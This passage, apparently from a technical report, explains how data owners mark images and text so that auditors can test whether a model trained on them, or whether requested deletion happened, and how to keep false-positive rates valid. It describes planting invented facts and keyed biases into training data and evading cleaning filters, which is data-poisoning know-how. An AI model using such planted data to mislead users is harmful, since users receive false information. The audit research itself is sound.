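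When training used random crops, marking the same 1% of images gave a p-value of about 1.4 in 100,000. Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that the crops serve as varied training images whose features all align with the same secret direction. So the test's power depends heavily on a training setting that the provider chooses and the owner may never learn. At the one-in-a-million false-positive rate common in watermarking, the detector would have missed the 1% mark in every model in the table except the ResNet-50. The photographer's 5,000 pictures among a million others are about 0.5% of the training data, half the smallest share in these experiments.

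The ImageNet experiments also favoured the owner because the marking network was trained on the same collection as the models being tested. A photographer would rarely know what else the company trains on. To simulate this, Sablayrolles and colleagues used the ImageNet network to mark pictures from Places205, a collection of 2.4 million scenes. With 10% of the data marked, the p-value was about 0.0005, and with 20% it was about 10⁻⁸. They report no results for smaller shares.

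All of this requires white-box access. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the model's *loss* (its error) on marked and unmarked versions of the same pictures. A lower loss on the marked versions suggests that the model learned from them. This worked only when at least 20% of the training data was marked. With less, the model did better on the unmarked versions. Sablayrolles and colleagues add that this comparison doesn't provide a rigorous hypothesis test. *Distillation* works better. The auditor trains a second network to imitate the first one's output probabilities and runs the white-box test on the copy. Marking 2% of the data was then enough for a p-value below 0.001 (last row of the table). But the auditor needs the full list of probabilities for a very large number of queries, which a commercial provider may not allow.

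*On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) later repeated the method on several other image collections and found that the white-box test, which uses the model's weights, did not work in every setting. The difference in loss had the expected sign every time, and it grew with the number of classes and the share of marked pictures. The white-box test may have failed in some settings partly because fewer classes give Fisher's method fewer p-values to combine.

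The survey *SoK* (2024) tested radioactive marks on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on the face dataset PubFig. With 10% of the data marked, the audit was correct in 94% to 96% of cases. After ten more rounds of ordinary training on unmarked data, its accuracy fell to between 87% and 93%. These figures combine false positives and missed detections, so they don't give the power at a fixed α. They do show that a mark can fade through further training even when nobody is trying to delete data.

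### Later marks for image classifiers

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) keeps the random key but lets the owner test a model without seeing its weights. Each key is a picture of random noise paired with a randomly chosen class label. The owner alters a few ordinary pictures so that a model trained on them will give the noise picture its secret label. The owner first works out how training on the noise picture would change a model's weights, then adjusts real pictures from the key's class until training on them would change the weights in nearly the same direction. By default, the method alters 0.1% of ImageNet, about 1,300 pictures, and leaves their labels correct.

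The auditor sends the noise pictures to the model and counts how often the secret label is among its top k answers. If the model never learned from the altered pictures, this happens with probability k/C for each key, where C is the number of classes. This holds even for a model that gives every noise picture the same k answers, because the secret labels are random. With 1,000 classes and k = 10, the probability is 1%, so three successes in ten keys give a binomial p-value of about 0.0001. The argument is slightly weaker in practice because Bouaziz and colleagues generate 20 keys and keep the ten that seem easiest to plant, which could favour labels that models tend to give to noise anyway.

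This method is clearly more practical than the 2020 one. The test needs only a model's top answers, not its weights or full probabilities, and a marked share one-tenth the size of the smallest that Sablayrolles and colleagues tried. It also has a proper null distribution, which the black-box loss comparison lacked. Earlier black-box marks relied on backdoor triggers, and Bouaziz and colleagues say nobody had shown how a model not trained on marked data would respond to them. Detection was strong when the provider trained much as the owner had assumed, and weaker overall with other architectures and training recipes. However, the reported p-values combine results from four trained models, and an auditor usually has only one.

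*HoneyImage* (2025) tests separately whether a model was trained on each marked picture. The owner trains two trial models on separate halves of the collection, looks for pictures that are hard to classify for the model that wasn't trained on them, and alters those pictures to leave a stronger signal. This choice fits an earlier finding by Sablayrolles and colleagues that their classifiers relied more on the mark in classes that were hard to classify. The test compares a difference in loss with a threshold, which the owner adjusts to balance false positives against missed detections. Knowing which pictures a model learned from is useful for a deletion request, but the test's false-positive rate doesn't follow from a random key, so it has to be measured on other models.

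### Marks that reappear in generated images

An auditor can look for the mark directly in an image generator's output, without access to the weights. It is harder to make the mark survive training. Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. Many of them first compress each picture into a shorter list of numbers. *BitMark* (2025) cites findings that this compression and the added noise destroy watermarks in diffusion models when someone trains a second model on the marked images.

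BitMark works on a different type of generator, which builds a picture bit by bit. It makes some bit patterns more frequent than others, and these patterns could be reliably detected in the output of other models fine-tuned on the marked pictures. However, BitMark adds the mark while a picture is being generated, so it doesn't help a photographer with existing photographs.

DIAGNOSIS, an early method for marking existing photographs, slightly warps every picture and trains a classifier to recognise the warp. In a test described in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025), the classifier recognised the warp in all the pictures from a generator fine-tuned on 783 marked portraits, but the generator's pictures were much worse. *HMARK* (2025) instead changes the meaning-related features inside a diffusion model, where a small shift can survive training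 without degrading the picture. Its mark can also carry a message, such as the owner's identity.

The most thorough comparison is in *SpectralCanary* (Ho, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026), which blends a single secret picture, the canary, into every picture of a collection. The method splits each picture into frequencies and moves the lowest ones, which describe its broad light and dark areas, about 2% of the way towards those of the canary, with the effect fading gradually at higher frequencies. Marking takes 0.39 seconds per picture. The owner also trains a small classifier to tell the marked pictures from the originals, and the auditor later uses it to score the suspect generator's output.

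The choice of low frequencies matches the 1997 advice of Cox and colleagues to put a watermark where the eye would notice its removal. Ho and colleagues tested this choice by changing low, middle and high frequencies by the same total amount. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate for low frequencies was 17 percentage points higher than for high ones on drawings of Pokémon characters and 89 points higher on medical images.

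They then fine-tuned two versions of the generator Stable Diffusion on the Pokémon drawings, with and without changes to the training data such as new captions or regenerated pictures. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found the mark in 91.1% of single generated pictures on average, against 73.2% for the next-best method. With 30 pictures per model, it classified 94.8% of models correctly. It did worst on Stable Diffusion 3.5 when the pictures were randomly altered during training, classifying only 58.5% of models correctly, which is not much better than chance. Random crops had strengthened the mark in the 2020 classifiers, so an owner can't assume that a given training setting will always strengthen or always weaken the mark.

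Ho and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on generators they had trained on unmarked versions of the same pictures. An auditor in a real dispute would need other clean models and would have to trust that they resemble the suspect one. Most of the experiments used only one canary, so they can't show how the score would vary over many random keys. By default, every picture in the fine-tuning collection carried the mark. Ho and colleagues state that their evaluation does not cover a marked collection mixed into a larger unmarked one, which is the photographer's situation.

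## Marking text so that a language model carries the mark

An image can be marked by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Characters can't be changed slightly, so a mark in text has to add characters, replace them or alter the choice of words. Text does give the auditor one advantage, because a language model assigns a probability to any passage. The model splits the passage into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The loss tends to be lower on text from the training data than on similar text from elsewhere.

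### Random strings and look-alike letters

Wei and colleagues generate a random string of characters from a secret seed, which serves as the key, and append the string to every document in a collection before publication. A novelist could add the same 20 characters to the end of 200 stories, or hide them in the code of the stories' web pages.

Wei and colleagues' other mark replaces letters with identical-looking characters from Unicode, the standard that gives each character its own number. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", for example, look the same but have different numbers. The mark uses 28 such replacements. In the simpler version, the seed determines which of the 28 letters to replace throughout the collection. In the word-level version, it determines the replacements separately for each word in the vocabulary. Readers see nothing unusual, but the model receives rare tokens. The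 tokenizer of GPT-2, an early language model, has a single token for "have" but splits marked versions of the word into three or four tokens.

After training, the auditor compares the real mark with others that the owner could have drawn:

1. Compute the model's average loss on the real mark.
2. Draw m other seeds in the same way, and compute the loss on the marks they would have produced.
3. Count how many of these alternatives have a loss at least as low as the real mark's. Call this number b.

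The p-value is then

p = (1 + b)/(m + 1)

Suppose the auditor tries 999 alternatives and four of them score at least as well as the real string. Then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. If the model never learned from the marked stories, a p-value this low occurs 0.5% of the time. The added 1s count the real string as one of the possible draws. Without them, p would be zero whenever the real string outscored every alternative, which happens by chance once in 1,000 tests.

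With 999 alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) used a million keys to reach one in a million with a different text mark. When the real mark beats every alternative, Wei and colleagues report how many standard deviations it is from the average alternative. Four standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 3 in 100,000 if the losses follow a bell curve, which they roughly did.

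### How many documents the string has to be in

Wei and colleagues trained models with 70 million weights on 100 million tokens, using each document once. Detection improved quickly as they put the string into more documents, but improved little beyond about 200 documents. Repetition eventually stops helping because the loss on the string can't fall below zero. A longer string still helps because averaging over more tokens brings the alternatives' scores closer together, just as averaging over more coefficients reduces the noise in a spread-spectrum detector. The word-level Unicode mark was about as strong as a 20-character string.

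Several owners may use the same method with different seeds. Random strings hardly interfere with each other, but Unicode marks weaken each other. A word has only about 2.5 replaceable letters on average, so there are few ways to spell it with look-alikes. Once enough owners have marked their documents, the training data contains most of these spellings. The model's loss then also drops on the alternative spellings, so the real mark stands out less.

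The mark can also weaken as the rest of the training data grows. Wei and colleagues marked 256 documents with an 80-character string, and the small model's loss on the string rose as they enlarged the training set towards 12 billion tokens. A model with 410 million weights had roughly the same loss throughout. Larger models memorise more, so marks may remain detectable as developers enlarge models and datasets together.

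Wei and colleagues checked this on BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights and mostly public training data. The data includes many *hashes*, nearly random strings of digits and letters that programs compute from files. They treated these as accidental marks and compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same length. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in 341 billion tokens. Some 128-character hashes stood out by more than ten standard deviations after as few as 12 occurrences, while 32-character ones needed more than 100. Two long hashes gave weak results despite many occurrences, because most of those occurrences were in the same document. An owner should therefore spread the mark over many documents.

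### Getting past data cleaning

Developers clean text before training on it, which can remove a mark before it reaches the model. Converting look-alike letters back to ordinary ones erases a Unicode mark completely. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the 2024 work, found that random strings are more robust to routine cleaning. Ten copies of a 10-character string passed a filter for long repeated passages and another for near-identical documents. But a third filter, designed to find marks, easily caught the strings by looking for sequences with an unusual combination of frequency and loss. Longer strings are easier to detect in the model but more likely to be caught by the filter for repeated passages.

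Cui and colleagues proposed marking a collection with invented facts instead. They made up a dish called Heritage Pie and randomly chose its country of origin (Argentina) and its ingredients (pheasant, okra and papaya). They then had a language model write many different passages about it, which got past all three filters. The auditor compares the model's loss on the chosen combination with its loss on 1,000 others, such as a Heritage Pie from France with turkey.

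They added 1,000 such passages to 100 million tokens of further training for OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion weights. The true combination then stood out by 5.4 standard deviations, and by 4.6 after another round of training to answer questions. The auditor can also ask about the pie, which requires only chat access. When asked, the model gave the planted answers 76.5% of the time. The drawback is that users can now get false information from the model, such as that a nonexistent pie comes from Argentina.

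Other marks change the owner's words. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with even less predictable synonyms, which leaves no strange characters for a filter to catch.

### A keyed bias towards certain words

Another kind of mark comes from the watermarks companies use to identify AI-written text. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic announced a related method for Claude in August 2026, according to Simons's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). Neither company's key would help a novelist, who would have to run a model with their own key and have it reword the stories.

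In the version most of the research uses, the generating program combines the key with the last few tokens, often two, and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a *green list* and a *red list*. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before choosing the next one, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. This δ is unrelated to the one in (ε, δ)-unlearning. If green tokens would otherwise have half the probability, δ = 4 raises their share to 98%. In practice the effect is smaller because the next token is often nearly certain. In one exam question reworded with δ = 4, 73% of the tokens were green.

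A model trained on such text picks up a slight preference for the green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed how to detect this preference. The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so the preference appears only after token sequences that occurred in the marked text. The auditor therefore feeds marked text into the suspect model and checks at each position whether the model's most probable next token is green.

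Suppose the green list is half the vocabulary and the auditor checks 10,000 different positions, counting repeated phrases only once so that the p-value stays valid. An unmarked model should pick a green token about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. If the suspect model picks one 5,200 times, the p-value is about 3 in 100,000, though the bias is only two percentage points.

Sander and colleagues had one model write 100,000 marked instructions and answers, then used them in varying proportions to *fine-tune* another model, that is, to train it further on a smaller collection. When 1% of the data was marked, an auditor who had the marked texts and could see the model's predictions got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. With the same texts but only the model's written answers, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰. To get a p-value below 10⁻⁵, an auditor who had only other texts marked with the same key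 needed about 5% of the data to be marked with access to the predictions, and about 10% without it.

The preference partly survives further training. With 10% of the data marked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the average p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *TextSeal* (2026) confirmed, using a newer watermark, that a model trained on another model's marked output inherits the mark.

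Fine-tuning datasets are small, so marked text can easily make up several percent of the data. Marked text is usually a tiny share of the data in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with a billion weights on 10 billion tokens, repeatedly inserting marked exam questions into the training data. Their test for the mark gave a p-value of about 0.001 when the inserted questions had inflated accuracy on one exam by 5%.

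Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried a similar amount of pretraining with marked documents about fictional events. After a single pass through about half a million marked tokens, 0.005% of the total, they could not distinguish the result from that of a model trained on unmarked copies. As with the 1% mark in classifiers trained on centre crops, an auditor would probably have found no mark even if nothing had been deleted. Eight or 16 passes left a clear signal in models trained from scratch, but a much weaker one in a model already pretrained on other text.

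In the same experiments, membership inference tests based on the model's loss detected the documents almost perfectly, even after one pass. So the model had learned from the documents, though the green-list test didn't detect it. But the loss-based tests require comparison texts or models that the auditor knows to be clean, and they don't provide a p-value from a random key.

### Comparing a published version with private ones

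Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, combine the greater sensitivity of loss with random keys. The owner has a language model reword each document several times, with a different key each time, then publishes one version and keeps the others secret. The auditor later computes the suspect model's *perplexity* on every version, which is e raised to the average loss per token. For document i, the difference is

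dᵢ = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

A model that learned from the published versions should predict them better, so the differences should be negative on average. The test statistic is t = d̄/(s/√n), where d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of documents. With 1,000 documents, a mean difference of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 3, t is about −3.2 and the p-value is about 0.0008.

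Some documents are much harder to predict than others, and comparing versions of the same document removes most of this noise. Rastogi and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four marked exams. Each exam appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the data. Paired comparisons gave p-values from about 0.000007 to 0.0007, while unpaired comparisons gave 0.02 to 0.14. Rewordings without a keyed bias also gave weaker results, perhaps because the bias makes the text slightly unusual and therefore easier to memorise.

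These p-values may overstate the evidence. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) applied the test to models never trained on marked text and found false-positive rates of up to 15.8% at a threshold meant to give 5%. Still, the approach looks promising for small collections. *Perturb Your Data* (2025), which also marks text by choosing among paraphrases, detected collections that each made up less than 0.001% of 5 billion training tokens.

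The owner also has to accept the rewording. Rastogi and colleagues showed researchers marked versions of their own abstracts. Of the 40 marked abstracts, the researchers accepted or preferred 28 as they stood, and asked for minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. Novelists would probably be less willing to accept changes to their wording.

### Reading a mark from generated text alone

Most of these tests need token probabilities or predictions, which many commercial providers don't reveal. Huang and colleagues designed a mark that an auditor can detect from ordinary chatbot answers. The owner randomly picks 250 pairs of common words and has a language model edit the documents so the words in each pair appear together more often. In a question about protecting animal habitats, for example, the edits added "people" and "planet" and removed "activity" and "animals".

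The auditor asks the suspect model for thousands of new texts and counts how many of the secret pairs occur together unusually often, compared with all other possible pairs. Suppose 10% of all pairs occur together that often. A random set of 250 pairs would contain about 25 of these, and the probability of finding 40 or more is about 0.002. As in other tests with a random key, this calculation holds for any model.

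Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on marked exam questions, making three passes over the questions. At a 5% false-positive rate, the new test found the mark in 58 of 60 runs. TRACE, a test based on the same family of watermarks as Gemini's and Claude's, found it in 36, and the green-list test on generated text found it in 10. When marked text made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning data, the new test's median p-value was still below 0.05 for all four models. At 0.7%, it was below 0.05 only for the two larger models. Huang and colleagues did not test pretraining, where the marked share would usually be far smaller.

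### How the marks compare

| Mark | What a reader notices | Data cleaning and edits | Access the auditor needs | Marked text in a successful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | Odd characters, unless hidden | Short strings pass routine filters but are easy to target | Token probabilities | About 90 occurrences in 341 billion tokens |
| Look-alike letters | Nothing | Converting the letters back erases it | Token probabilities | Similar to a 20-character string |
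| Invented facts | False passages, unless hidden | Passed all three filters | Generated text | 1,000 passages added to 100 million tokens |
| Green-list bias | Reworded text | Deleting words weakens it greatly | Predictions, or many generated answers | 1% of fine-tuning data |
| Private rewordings | Reworded text | Deleting words weakens it | Token probabilities | Under 0.001% of 6.7 billion tokens, seen once |
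| Word pairs | Small changes of wording | Often survives deletions and synonyms | Generated text | 3.3% of fine-tuning data |

The amounts in the last column come from different models and stages of training, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The results on edits are easier to compare, because Huang and colleagues tested three of the marks on the same model. Randomly deleting words from one set of marked exam questions raised the green-list test's p-value from about 5 in a billion to 0.059, but raised the word-pair test's p-value to only 0.007. Look-alike letters can make text less useful to legitimate users. When Rastogi and colleagues put them into a trivia exam, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 68.9% to 44.3%. The model scored 66.3% on their own reworded version.

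Hidden strings and invented facts let a novelist mark stories without changing the wording, but this also makes the marks easy to separate from the prose. If a company's web scraper collects only the visible text, the company can train a model on every story without including the mark. A bias in the wording is part of the stories, so the company would have to rewrite them to remove it.

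## What keeps the false-positive rate valid

The tests with a trustworthy p-value all compare the owner's key, directly or through a formula, with keys that nobody used. Their false-positive rate is valid however the provider trained the model, if the owner drew the key at random and the model is independent of the key. Independence means that a different key would have led to the same model, or to the same probability distribution over models. Owners, providers and auditors can all break these conditions, often by accident.

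### Why the guarantee holds for any model

Suppose the owner draws a key k₁ at random, and the auditor later draws M − 1 control keys in the same way. The detector gives each key a score on the model f. Let R be the number of keys, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is R/M, and the proof that it is valid takes four steps:

1. Fix the model f. Since f does not depend on k₁, knowing f reveals nothing about which of the M keys is the real one.
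2. Swapping the real key with a control key therefore leaves all probabilities unchanged. Statisticians call such keys *exchangeable*.
3. The real key is then equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, so Pr[R ≤ r] ≤ r/M. Ties can only make R larger.
4. This is true for every f, so it is also true on average over the randomness of training.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, prove the same bound for an auditor who ranks the real key among all possible keys. Their example is a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article.

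The proof does not depend on the model's design or on how the scores for different passages relate to each other. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang prove their guarantee for the word-pair mark in the same way, then check it by testing 1,000 random keys on two models not trained on marked text. The share of false positives generally stayed at or below the chosen α.

The control keys have to go through the same procedure as the real one. Wei and colleagues mark the documents again with each alternative seed, which makes the scores exchangeable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead score text that already carries the real mark against a million control keys. This takes less computation, but the text depends on the real key, so the random draw of keys alone no longer guarantees exchangeability. The shortcut still worked well in their experiments, where the p-values pooled over many keys were close to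 uniform on models trained without the marks.

### Why membership inference lacks this guarantee

Membership inference uses data that nobody randomised. If a model has a low loss on a novelist's story, the auditor has to ask what the loss would have been if the company had trained the model without that story. The auditor can't observe a model trained that way. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can produce one for a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and retraining would cost too much.

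They show with a small example why testing other stories doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model not trained on story x has a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, depending on randomness in training, and always has a loss of 1 on other unseen stories. An auditor who treats a loss below 0.5 as proof that the model was trained on x would wrongly accuse the company half the time, yet a check on the other unseen stories would suggest a false-positive rate of zero. If the owner had drawn x at random from 1,000 candidates, this unusual story would be chosen only once in 1,000 draws on average, and the rank test would allow for that.

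Other researchers have proposed comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts. This comparison is unfair because final versions tend to be more polished, but Zhang and colleagues consider the effects of publication a more serious problem. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the books, would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text about Leo Osborne, because its training data depends on which name she picked.

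An accused company can use such weaknesses in its defence. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often misclassify close neighbours of training examples as training examples. They describe how a company could show a judge the high error rate on these neighbours.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) partly answers this objection. In a controlled study of the language model OLMo 2, it found error rates too high for accusations about most individual documents, but good support for claims about a whole corpus from a few dozen documents. However, the researchers knew which documents the model had trained on. An outside auditor would still need a suitable comparison group, and differences between subjects can look like evidence of training. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference in laboratory settings,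 where researchers can train models with and without the data. For commercial models, they recommend random strings, watermarks or extracting long passages word for word.

### Choosing the key before seeing the model

An owner who tries 1,000 keys on a finished model and presents the best one as the real key can expect a p-value of about 0.001. A meaningful phrase is also a poor key, even if the owner chose it years earlier, because it may appear elsewhere in the model's training data.

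The owner can prevent such doubts by registering the key before publishing the data. To keep the key secret, the owner deposits only its cryptographic hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the key but lets anyone verify it once the owner discloses it. The register should also record how the owner drew the key and how many keys were registered. Otherwise someone could register 1,000 keys and later reveal only the one with the best score.

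Control keys should be ones that nobody used for marking. If the model learned from data marked with some of them, those keys score higher and the real key stands out less. This lowers the power of the test but does not cause false accusations.

Even a properly drawn key can have a false-positive rate above the stated one, because the guarantee is an average over all the keys the owner might have drawn. If 90% of keys never gave a false positive and the other 10% gave one in a tenth of cases, the average would still be 1%. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested detectors of AI-written text for this problem, using 1,000 keys per method and a threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate. For the green-list watermark, the average was below 1%, but about one key in ten wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of ordinary passages. The green list of such a key happens to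 contain many common word pairs, so ordinary text from any source scores high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found an unlucky key in their tests on models. For a single test of one model, the false-positive rate averaged over keys is the right guarantee. But an unlucky key may give a false positive again on the company's next model, so repeating the test with the same key is weaker confirmation than it appears.

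A stricter threshold limits this risk. If the false-positive rate averages at most 0.0025% over all keys, no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because a larger share would push the average too high. The probability of drawing one of those keys, or of getting a false positive from any other key, is then at most 1%. With this threshold, none of the keys that Dao and colleagues tested had a false-positive rate above 1.5%. The detection rate for the green-list watermark fell from 99.8% to 99.3% on passages of 1,000 tokens, but for another method, GaussMark, it fell from 99.4% to 89.4%. A rank test at this level needs at least 39,999 control keys.

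### Copies from elsewhere and descendants of the old model

Suppose a fan site has reposted the novelist's stories with their hidden strings. The company deletes everything it took from the novelist's own site and retrains from scratch, but the fan site's copies are still in the retain set, so the new model learns the strings too. The detector will probably report a mark, and α doesn't limit how often this happens because the new model isn't independent of the key.

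The risk depends on the type of mark. A hidden string spreads only when someone copies the page's code, but a bias in the wording also spreads through long quotations. Zhang and colleagues recommend random text that only a web crawler is likely to read, so that nobody discusses or quotes it.

The owner can use a different key for each place of publication, such as a personal website and a magazine. A positive result for the magazine's key then points to the magazine's copies. But each key marks fewer documents, which makes it harder to detect. Once the owner discloses a hidden string, the company can also search the retain set for it.

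The company may also bring the mark back through its own old model. It might delete the photographer's pictures and train a new classifier from random weights, but use the old classifier to label the new training pictures. In the 2020 radioactive-data experiments, the mark was detectable in a network trained to imitate another network's outputs. An old language model's text can similarly pass on a preference for green tokens. In both cases the new model may depend on the key even though its training data contains none of the original files.

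To rule this out, the provider needs records of which earlier models supplied weights, labels or synthetic data for each training run. It can then replace anything that came from a model trained on the forget set. For synthetic text, the auditor can also run the detector on the dataset itself. If the mark did come back through an earlier model, the positive result reflects some real influence of the forget set rather than a statistical accident.

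### When 10,000 queries are worth only 500

In the earlier green-list example, the model picked a green token at 5,200 of 10,000 positions, which gave a p-value of about 3 in 100,000. That figure assumes the positions are independent.

Now suppose the text consists of 500 phrases, each repeated 20 times, and the model always gives the same answer to the same phrase. There are only 500 independent answers, and 260 of them are green. A fair coin gives at least 260 heads in 500 tosses about 20% of the time, so the correct p-value is about 0.20. An auditor who counted all 10,000 answers separately and used a 1% threshold would get a false positive about 31% of the time.

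Weaker correlations can also raise the false-positive rate. If answers fall into groups of m with a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of the total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent answers. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, this factor is 2.9, which raises the p-value for 5,200 green tokens from 0.00003 to about 0.01.

Removing repeated phrases helps, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the usual formulas could still fail after careful removal. Control keys work better. If the auditor scores every key on the same 10,000 positions, the repetitions also widen the spread of the control scores, and about 20% of the control keys should reach 5,200 by chance.

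The test that compares a published rewording with private ones has a related problem. One key determines the wording of all the published documents, and a few other keys determine the private versions. If the published key happens to favour words that are easy for the model to predict, all the published documents look slightly more familiar. The t-test counts this shared advantage as independent evidence from each document, which is how Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang explain its high false-positive rates. Adding documents makes the problem worse, because the estimated noise shrinks while the shared advantage stays the same.

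A *grouped permutation* avoids this by reshuffling only what the owner randomised. If one key marks the whole collection, the auditor has to swap the entire published collection with an entire private one. With four private collections, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, which is too large to be useful as evidence. The owner would do better to choose at random, separately for each document, which version to publish.

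*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) does this for pictures. The data owner makes two marked versions of each picture, publishes one chosen by coin toss and keeps the other secret. The auditor then compares the two versions' membership inference scores. If the model never learned from the published pictures, the published version should score higher half of the time. The auditor queries 16 distorted copies of each version but averages the results, so each picture counts only once. *RepoMark* (2025) applies the same idea to code, with variable names as the mark and several secret alternatives for each published version. The false-positive rate holds even if the membership score is inaccurate, because the coin tosses determine the null distribution.

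### Trying again until the result is significant

An auditor who tries five independent statistics at α = 5% has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The choice of settings for a single detector can matter as much as the choice of statistic. When Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang tried five settings of the TRACE detector on one marked exam, the median p-values for Llama 3 8B ranged from 0.044 to 0.22. This model had learned from the marked exam, but the same freedom to choose settings would also produce more false positives for models that had not.

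The simplest way to keep the false-positive rate valid is to choose one statistic in advance. If the auditor uses several, they can divide α by the number of statistics or apply the same selection rule, such as taking the best of five, to every control key. The auditor can also safely choose a threshold after seeing the model's outputs, as long as the choice doesn't use the key.

Stopping early is a problem for the same reason. If the auditor checks the p-value after every batch of queries and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, each check adds another chance of a false positive. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) reports that, in a simulation of probability forecasts such as weather forecasts, common tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis up to 15% of the time under such stopping. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the number of queries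 beforehand or by using a test that remains valid at any stopping time.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such tests as bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, for each of the photographer's pictures, bets a fifth of the current total that the model will favour the published version. A win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and the total stays the same on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every picture and reject the null hypothesis the first time it reaches 1/α, and the false-positive rate will still be at most α.

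If the model favours the published version 60% of the time, betting a fifth of the money on each picture typically brings it to 20 units after about 150 pictures. At 55%, the money typically doesn't grow with bets of a fifth, but with bets of a tenth it reaches 20 units after about 600 pictures. The size of the bet affects the test's power but not the false-positive bound, as long as the auditor sets it before seeing the next result.

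Huang, Gong and Reiter use a different sequential test for the same purpose. It queries pictures in random order and keeps updating a confidence interval for how many published versions would win if the auditor tested them all. With 5,000 pictures and a 5% false-positive bound, it stops when the lower end of the interval reaches about 2,640. Half of the 5% allows for the chance that a model not trained on the published versions would produce that many wins by luck, and the other half allows for errors in the interval. When marked pictures made up 10% of the CIFAR-100 training data, the test detected them in all 20 runs. It checked about 95 pictures on average when it had the model's full probabilities and the correct labels.

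Each picture in these tests has its own coin toss. But a single random string gives only one draw of the key, however many queries the auditor makes, so a rank test with a fixed number of queries suits it better. Testing many providers or owners adds further chances of error, so it needs its own correction.

### Two meanings of a false positive

In the statistical sense, a false positive is a report of a mark in a model that never learned from marked data. The survey *SoK* also gives the legal meaning, in which an innocent model owner is identified as an infringer. The α of a mark test limits only the rate of statistical false positives.

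Suppose the company deletes the photographer's pictures and retrains, as the law in this example requires, but the retain set includes copies that the photographer licensed to a picture agency. A positive result would correctly indicate that the model learned from marked pictures, but it would not show that the company ignored the request. Suppose one in ten compliant companies has such copies, and the test has a power of 90% when they are present and a false-positive rate of 1% otherwise. A compliant company then has a 9.9% chance of a positive result (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01).

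Marked data supports a more reliable statistical claim than membership inference, but neither can prove on its own that a company misused a record. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a high membership score cannot prove an individual copyright or licensing claim, because it may reflect similar content instead of the exact record. A mark shows more specifically that marked material influenced the model, but an exact copy carries the same mark whether or not the company had permission to use it. Before accusing the company, the auditor needs evidence of where the remaining copies came from and whether the deletion request covered them.

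## Why an undetected mark does not by itself certify deletion

Suppose the company's model carries the photographer's mark as strongly as the marked file did in the spread-spectrum example. The test statistic T then averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The photographer requests deletion, the company says it has complied, and the auditor measures T = 0.02. A model that never learned from the pictures would score at least that high 42% of the time, so the auditor has no reason to accuse the company. But a model that kept a fifth of the mark would score 0.02 or less 21% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the company complied.

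Whether an undetected mark certifies deletion depends on how often the detector misses the mark in models that learned from the marked data and still show the effect. The false-positive rate doesn't measure this.

### What partial deletion does to the power

Approximate unlearning can weaken a mark without removing it. If a fraction r of the mark remains, T averages 0.5r, which is 5r standard deviations above zero. The power formula for the spread-spectrum detector then becomes

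power = Φ(5r − z_α)

| Mark remaining | Power at α = 5% | Power at α = 1% | Power at α = 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.96% | 99.6% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 57% | 1.2% |
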